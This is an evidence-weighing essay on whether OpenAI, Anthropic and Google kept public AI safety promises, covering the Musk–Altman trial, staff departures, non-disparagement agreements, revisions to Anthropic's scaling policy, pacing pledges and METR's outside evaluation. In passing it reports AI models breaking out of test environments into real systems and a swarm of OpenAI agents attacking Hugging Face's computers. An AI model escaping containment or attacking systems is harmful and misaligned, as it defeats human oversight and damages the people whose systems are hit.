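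Another weakness of private notes is that people use them to try out thoughts. In September 2017 Brockman wondered how to make a billion dollars, and in November he worried about moral bankruptcy. Neither entry alone shows his settled view. Together they are good evidence that he had both motives that autumn, but weak evidence of what he would do in 2026 with a company worth hundreds of billions.

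### What the public heard

On 31 January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan for OpenAI's future, in which he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he thought, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and have a reputation for serving other researchers. He seems to have wanted safety for its own sake, not only for the reputation it brought. In the same list he wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he was writing privately to someone who already shared that worry. He also told Musk that investors had a "very large appetite" and that Altman was designing a new way to raise money, so he wasn't hiding the commercial plans from Musk altogether.

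OpenAI gave the public a simpler picture. Its filings for 2016 and 2017 described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026). But during 2017 its founders had privately concluded that they could not reach that goal without investors, who would want a return. The phrase was still in the filing for 2019, the year OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI could reply that the phrase described the nonprofit's own aim. It corrected another claim sooner. In 2018 it dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", according to Willison, a software developer who compared the filings year by year.

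In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for "a new commercial venture" selling AI hardware and training services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. Scott did not oppose commerce, and Microsoft later invested billions, so his surprise is a fair guide to what an informed outsider thought OpenAI had promised.

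A month later OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it on 10 April. In the Charter, OpenAI declared that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning a duty to act in humanity's interests. Brockman had used nearly the same words in January as a reason for remaining a nonprofit, but the word "nonprofit" does not appear in the Charter.

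In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and investors that could compromise the benefit to humanity. An attentive reader could have guessed that OpenAI would raise money, but could not have known that the founders had favoured a for-profit since the previous summer, or that one of them had just described a commercial venture to Microsoft. I think OpenAI was sincere in the Charter about its aim but said little about how it planned to pursue it.

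The private emails also make OpenAI's well-known promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and help it instead, less convincing. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" enough to qualify. It is hard to imagine the founders judging DeepMind value-aligned in 2018, when it was the rival they most expected to win.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said the new company would put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" and that investors had to sign agreements accepting this. Altman wrote to Musk that all investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". That may well have been true as a warning about risk, but the cap on investors' returns was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after investors had reached it. Someone who hears that investors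 should never expect a profit will probably not picture a limit that high. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap, or that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets to the new company.

### What the trial decided

Musk originally accused Altman and Brockman of fraud, along with breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Under California law, a promise "necessarily implies the intention to perform", so anyone who makes one without that intention misrepresents a fact. This is close to the test for a lying promise set out earlier, and a jury might have applied it to the notes and emails of 2017. But the judge dismissed the fraud claims at Musk's proposal three days before jury selection, so the jury would not be asked whether anyone had lied. Reuters reported that Musk wanted to simplify the case and keep jurors focused on whether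 OpenAI served humanity or was a "wealth machine".

*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, as saying that donors who dislike what a charity does with their money can usually only stop giving. The main exception is when they can prove that the charity lied to them when they gave.

When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he was an honest person, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed it to "yes" when Molo pressed him. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* also reports that Molo confronted him with testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that he would tell one person one thing and somebody else "completely the opposite". Altman said he had not seen the testimony. Asked whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, he said, "I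 have heard people say that."

A nervous answer under cross-examination is weak evidence. Murati's description is more serious, because a company whose chief executive tells different people opposite things can't give all its audiences the same account of its priorities. The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had similarly complained that he was not consistently candid with it, and the directors needed accurate information from him to put safety ahead of revenue. The board gave no examples at the time, and a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of the company's products. The two complaints may not be independent, since Murati had raised concerns about Altman before the board acted. Still, they came from people who had worked with him for years and had no stake in Musk's lawsuit.

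On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed in August 2024 and said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jurors thought he had known enough before August 2021.

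Both sides then claimed more than the jury had found. In a statement printed in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk promised to appeal and wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal, but the jury had made no such finding about the mission.

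The verdict is weak evidence that OpenAI was candid with Musk. If he knew enough to sue by 2021, the company can't have hidden everything from him. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit in August 2018, and Musk never replied. But the time limit for suing also starts when somebody *should* have found out, so the verdict doesn't show that anyone told him plainly.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had no objection to profit and was angry that OpenAI had succeeded without him. He had launched a rival, xAI, in 2023, and Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that when the founders discussed who would take control after Musk, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's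 nonprofit rather than to himself. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's restructuring, which would have helped xAI whatever his reasons were.

All this is a good reason to check Musk's quotations against the full documents, as OpenAI did with some success. But what Brockman wrote about himself still deserves consideration, because he wrote it more than five years before xAI existed.

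No comparable lawsuit has opened the private papers of Anthropic's founders, who may have written nothing like Brockman's notes, or something worse. OpenAI looks bad partly because outsiders have seen its internal documents, so its record can't show that Anthropic's leaders have purer motives. Most of the inside evidence about Anthropic comes from what its staff have chosen to say.

### Leaving and staying

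Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI before leading Anthropic, told Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why he left. He said that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to build powerful AI carefully, and that he thought pursuing it was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. This fits the emphasis on safety that Anthropic's founders have always given as their reason for leaving. He never claimed to have left to avoid commerce, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't contradict his account. But he gave that account as the head of a company that recruits people partly on the strength of it.

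Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had lost out to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. This is better evidence than most resignations provide, because a team leader knows whether his team got the computing power it needed, and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute his account. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, within weeks. He had made the complaint before he took the job, which weakens the objection that he had an interest in criticizing a competitor. His choice suggests that he thought Anthropic would treat the work better.

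Anthropic has also lost staff, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team and resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't describe any decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Readers who already distrusted the company took the letter as confirmation, but a thoughtful person could write the same about other organisations, such as a hospital or a church.

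Jacob Coxon was blunter when he resigned that September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he claimed both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also said that some of the people developing AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that his warning was no "marketing stunt". His words carried some weight because both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Shortly before he resigned, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

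Coxon made one claim about how dangerous AI is and another about how the companies behave. Two current Anthropic employees replied publicly in agreement. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, agreed with him about the danger and stayed in his job. That is strong evidence against David Sacks's suggestion that the company's warnings are a ploy, because a marketing campaign would be unlikely to have an employee endorse the fears of a colleague who had just accused the firm of gambling with people's lives. But someone can share Coxon's fears and still think that Anthropic handles the danger as well as anyone could, so Hubinger's agreement isn't evidence about whether the company puts racing first.

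In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in more detail why a worried person might work at Anthropic. He put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He joined anyway to help shape the character of Anthropic's models, because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere. He also worried about how the job would affect his thinking and his freedom to speak.

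In his essay, Carlsmith gave the arguments against his own decision to work at Anthropic before he had to defend the company as an insider, so readers can check whether his views later drift in its favour. But his reasoning justifies only that decision, given that Anthropic exists. It would still hold if the company did more harm than good overall, as long as Carlsmith reduced the harm.

### Shares and silence

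People who resign in public are unrepresentative of staff because they tend to be more alarmed or disillusioned than the colleagues they leave behind. Some fall out with a manager and only later say they left on principle. The people who stay may be biased too, because many own shares in a company that has become very valuable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers at a lab privately think the lab is reckless. Perhaps 20 would leave if each had to give up $100,000 in shares, but only two if each had to give up $10 million. An outsider who counted resignations would think the lab had become far more responsible, even though just as many researchers thought it reckless. As the shares become more valuable, a resignation is stronger evidence that the person who left sincerely objected, but a lack of resignations is weaker evidence that everyone else is content.

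A company can also use money to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

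Two months later Anthropic faced a similar complaint. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said that this didn't fit its mission and would stop, and that people who had signed were free to disclose that and to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's practice was milder because it offered some departing employees extra money to sign, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people already owned. But both companies asked the public to trust their safety work while paying or pressuring some of the best-informed witnesses to keep quiet about it, so nobody could infer anything from a former employee's silence. Both stopped only after outsiders complained.

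Even if they had signed no agreements and held no shares, most staff could testify better about what people at the lab believe than about how it acts. A researcher knows whether she and her close colleagues are frightened of what they are building. But unless she was in the room when executives set a release date, she may know little more than an outsider about why they chose it.

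## Promises compared with later conduct

Outsiders can't attend a company's release meetings, but they can compare its published promises with what it did afterwards. A broken promise doesn't prove the company lied, so it matters how the company prepared to keep the promise, how long it kept it, and whether it told people when it stopped.

### Staying behind the frontier

The oldest dispute about Anthropic concerns a promise, apparently never put in writing, not to advance the frontier of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, reportedly believed the company had such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen got much the same impression from a long talk with Dario Amodei in October 2022. As he remembers it, Anthropic would train very strong models for safety research but sell access only to its second-best ones, and it would wait for a rival to release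 something better before catching up. A critic of Anthropic reports that Nishad Singh had the same understanding. Singh was an executive at FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, which was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic's published wording was weaker. In its March 2023 essay *Core views*, the company said it kept some research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also disclosed that it had held Claude back at first and begun to deploy it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Investors could reasonably have read this as a policy, but Anthropic promised nothing about its later models.

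For a while, the company behaved as Branwen describes. Amodei told Time that he decided not to release the first Claude in the summer of 2022 to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that when Anthropic did offer the first Claude, it limited access to users it had approved. Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. The company advertised the model's lead and did not announce any change of policy.

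Some employees have since replied that the company only tended to stay behind in those years and never committed to doing so. Amodei's argument that a leader does more to raise its rivals' standards would be a good reason to abandon such a policy, but it isn't a reply to investors who say they had heard that the policy existed.

Three people have similar memories of what Amodei said, which makes a simple mishearing less likely, although Branwen wrote his account after he knew of Moskovitz's. The company's conduct up to 2023 suggests that Amodei meant roughly what they heard. But he may have described a plan that they took as a promise. If he knew they had taken it that way and were investing partly because of it, he should have corrected them. Nobody outside those conversations can say whether he knew.

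### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is much better documented. Anthropic first released it in September 2023 and calls it the first policy of its kind. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they could be and set out safeguards for each level. Anthropic wrote that the policy implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to put the safeguards in place.

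The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its decision publicly as far as it could. A commercial rival's lead alone would not have qualified. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended such policies that October in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, and Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had robust enough safety measures. Most people who heard of the promise therefore heard it without any condition about competitors.

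Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, added a footnote saying that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The new version also omitted the 2023 commitment to define the next safety level before training a model that had reached the current one. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which that standard applied.

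Anthropic kept much of the policy. It put a senior executive in charge, wrote down the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and applied those safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. A company that had never meant to honour the policy would have been less likely to do these things.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only while it had a "significant lead" over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

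Anthropic announced the change openly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that day that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. In its announcement, Anthropic added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the new version and is married to Daniela Amodei, argued that a pause by one careful company would achieve little if less careful ones carried on. He also thought that rigid commitments made when people understood the risks less well had sometimes misdirected effort.

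Max Tegmark gave the harshest reading, complaining that the labs "succumb to the incentives." Chris Painter of METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was more measured. He told Time that the change showed how far methods for assessing risk had fallen behind the technology. He approved of more openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

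Kaplan's reason is weak evidence that circumstances had changed. Competitors were already advancing quickly in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic's founders had justified starting the company by arguing that others would build powerful AI anyway. They could have foreseen that a pause would hurt the company most when a rival was close behind. The lack of regulation is a better excuse. In 2023 the White House was collecting safety commitments from the industry, and many people expected laws to follow. A company could reasonably have hoped then that it would not have to pause alone for long, but by 2026 that hope had mostly gone.

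### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI started a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to study how to control superintelligence, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

That wording promised less than many people assumed, because "secured to date" covered only the chips OpenAI had or had arranged to get by July 2023. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power and spread 20 of them evenly over four years, the team would get 5 units a year. If OpenAI's total then grew to 500 units, the team's share would be 1%.

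OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never used close to the share it was promised. OpenAI broke up the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike's public complaint about struggling for computing power fits this account.

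In his reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but he didn't say that the pledge had failed. In August 2024 he wrote that, "as we said last July", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. But in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for research on controlling superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include testing ordinary products before release, which the company had to do anyway. Altman could honestly have announced the new version as a replacement. By presenting it as the old promise, he gave people who hadn't kept the original text the impression that nothing had changed.

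### Google's ban on weapons

Google doesn't describe itself as a safety-focused lab, as Anthropic does, but its best-known promise about AI is a useful comparison. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote at the time that the field was evolving and that the company was willing to adapt its approach.

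Google let the drone contract expire. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also withdrew because it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have given up little by keeping its promise.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list that included its ban on weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published a post about the updated principles. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. They did not explicitly mention that the ban was gone, and most people learned of it from journalists. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that the deletion erased the work of many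 people at the company and meant that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill. Google responded that it would weigh benefits against risks and follow international law and human rights. Under that approach, Google can still refuse to build weapons but is no longer required to.

### Auditing many promises at once

Famous broken promises are a biased sample, because the promises companies keep get less coverage. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by checking a whole set of eight commitments that AI companies had made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a commitment on research into societal risks into whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances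 privacy and protects children. They looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than the first companies. Anthropic was among the six highest, all of which scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero.

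Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for actions they did not disclose. They acknowledged that a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and that the signatories had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A zero on model weight security could therefore mean that a company had no protections or that it had not disclosed them.

A high score can also mislead. OpenAI ranked first for a period in which it failed to keep its superalignment pledge. A company can earn a point for advancing safety research by publishing some, even if it has broken promises to its own researchers about access to chips. The audit is better evidence of whether companies let the public check their promises than of whether they keep them. For this reason, it recommends that governments ask for precise commitments, state what would count as meeting them,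 and require a report some months later.

Under version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic asks the public to rely on its risk reports, so it matters whether their arguments are sound. METR (2026) reviewed the analysis of AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

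### The promise to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei made a new kind of promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

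Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but made the others depend on coordination. Amodei also insisted that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

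Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that interpretation but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

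A leader who asks everyone to slow down together gives up less than one who slows down alone. Amodei was open about this in his essay, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The essay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would put safety ahead of its commercial position, but readers could see exactly what the company was offering to do by itself. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, described the whole industry as stuck, with no company willing to slow down first.

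Anthropic acted fairly quickly on the one step it took alone. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories it has defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

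CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and those with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs have intellectual property to protect. That seems a fair description. Anthropic kept most of the promise within five weeks and announced the exceptions itself.

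### Twice as fast

From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On 5 November, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

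The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal polls and because a faster programmer doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

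METR also said it might be wrong, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't judge this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the removals make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but he acknowledged that the removals also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

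Most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came before September, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had given it as his reason for wanting to slow down. He hadn't promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. Anthropic also invited METR in and let it publish an awkward result, which counts in favour of the company's honesty. But one of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training between September and October, so the company continued much as before for at least some weeks after Amodei's essay.

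The finding also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands. Anthropic's own employees interpret the threshold that is meant to restrain the company, which was always a weakness of the policy.

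### As long as necessary

Two weeks after METR's report, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over safety. The pledge covers both training and release, and it requires confidence that the systems will stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*.

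Amodei attached no condition about rivals to his pledge, which seems to conflict with version 3.0 of the RSP, the policy Anthropic had adopted in February. Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants three more months to test a model, and OpenAI is about to overtake the company. The policy would let Anthropic go ahead because it no longer has a significant lead, but the pledge would require it to wait. If Anthropic intends to follow the pledge, it should amend the policy. If it intends to follow the policy instead, Amodei misled listeners who had never read it by leaving out the exception. Investors could compare both the pledge and the policy with the account of pacing in Anthropic's prospectus.

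The pledge also sets no threshold for how much confidence is enough.

On 30 November Amodei announced some steps in this direction. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that he promised a longer delay if the work wasn't satisfactory by then, and that general releases of new frontier models were on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse. The company would also keep each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

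In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates the effect of these steps. According to his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months.

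If METR's figure is right and Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, it would have to give up about half of each year's progress to return to its earlier pace. The six-week delay is less than an eighth of a year and affects only one stage of the work. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. None of this breaks the pledge if Anthropic was confident in those models. But so far the company has slowed down much less than someone who heard Amodei's words at the listing might expect.

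Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but critics in Congress thought the whole approach was too weak. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But in the same sentence he called stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would still apply if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely. Thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong.

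A promise that depends on what rivals do can be honest. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends one in which a company announces that it has stopped training and resumes if nobody follows. But he warns that conditional promises are harder to carry out than they look, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why. Anthropic's "significant lead" condition has this problem. Test scores conflict, rivals keep their best models private, and the company judging whether it is ahead would lose money by deciding that it is. In an honest version, Anthropic would explain how it measures its lead and commit to announcing when it has used the exception, so that people could at least see how the condition was applied.

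### Which promises were sincere

OpenAI's 20% pledge looks the most like a promise that the company never properly meant. If Fortune's sources are right, the problems began within months, before any law or rival had made the pledge impossible to keep, and the company was refusing requests for far less computing power than it had promised. Sutskever and Leike probably meant it, since they wanted the chips, but the people who controlled the chips don't seem to have treated the pledge as binding. That may have been carelessness more than lying, though Altman's later rewording is harder to excuse.

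Google kept its ban for more than six years and turned down work partly because of it, which is good evidence that it was sincere in 2018. By 2025 both its business interests and its view of the world had changed. Its failing was leaving journalists to tell people that it had deleted the ban.

The RSP is harder to classify. Anthropic's preparations suggest that it meant to follow the policy, and it gave up the pause openly. But its leaders knew about competition from the beginning, so they may have had an unstated exception in mind when they wrote the first version, or they may have believed that they would pause and found out later that they wouldn't. Their emails from 2023 might show which is true, but nothing they have published does. There is also no way to tell whether Amodei changed his mind about the frontier or his investors misunderstood him, because the promise, if he made one,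 was spoken.

The pledge made at the listing is too recent to judge. The real test will come when a rival is about to overtake Anthropic and the company's safety staff ask for more time.

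## Choices that cost the lab money

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, posted a list of nine things Anthropic had done that made it look like any other company racing to build AI. Dario Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic business. Outsiders could learn something about the company's motives, without reading its emails, from a decision that only makes sense for people who care about safety, but it is hard to work out which decisions those are.

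### Two lists of nine

Calvin's list appears below with Amodei's answers, as thezvi summarises them.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Huge spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
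| Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the promise to pause | Needed for flexibility |
| A weaker, second safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude, which Anthropic later took back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
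| A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled it better |

"Ordinary business" is a good explanation for the chip deals. A company that wants to influence its rivals from the frontier needs enormous computing power, so it would sign those deals whether it cared mainly about safety or about money. It is a weaker explanation for the research spending, because Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and this spending helps it do that. He points out that the spending came before his September essay, but Anthropic could have cut it afterwards.

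He took responsibility for the last three items, although he seems to think the right number of mistakes isn't zero. All three concern what Anthropic said to legislators or the public. He admitted no mistakes in how the company builds its models or in the rules it sets for itself.

Amodei's list of costly choices included Anthropic's strict biology safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos models, its February dispute with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and its support for limits on chip exports to China. He also listed its work on a California safety law, an essay in which he called for government power to block models, its long public reports on risk, and a gift of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each. thezvi thought the costs were real, but that in several cases other legitimate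 considerations had forced the company's decision.

### How far a doubter should move

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab puts safety first and an 80% chance that it puts profit first, which gives odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The lab then gives up a lot of money for safety. The doubter thinks a safety-first lab would do this 60% of the time and a profit-first lab only 10% of the time, perhaps because it misjudged the cost. A safety-first lab is therefore six times as likely to make this choice, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, he should multiply his odds by six. They become 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance that the lab puts safety first.

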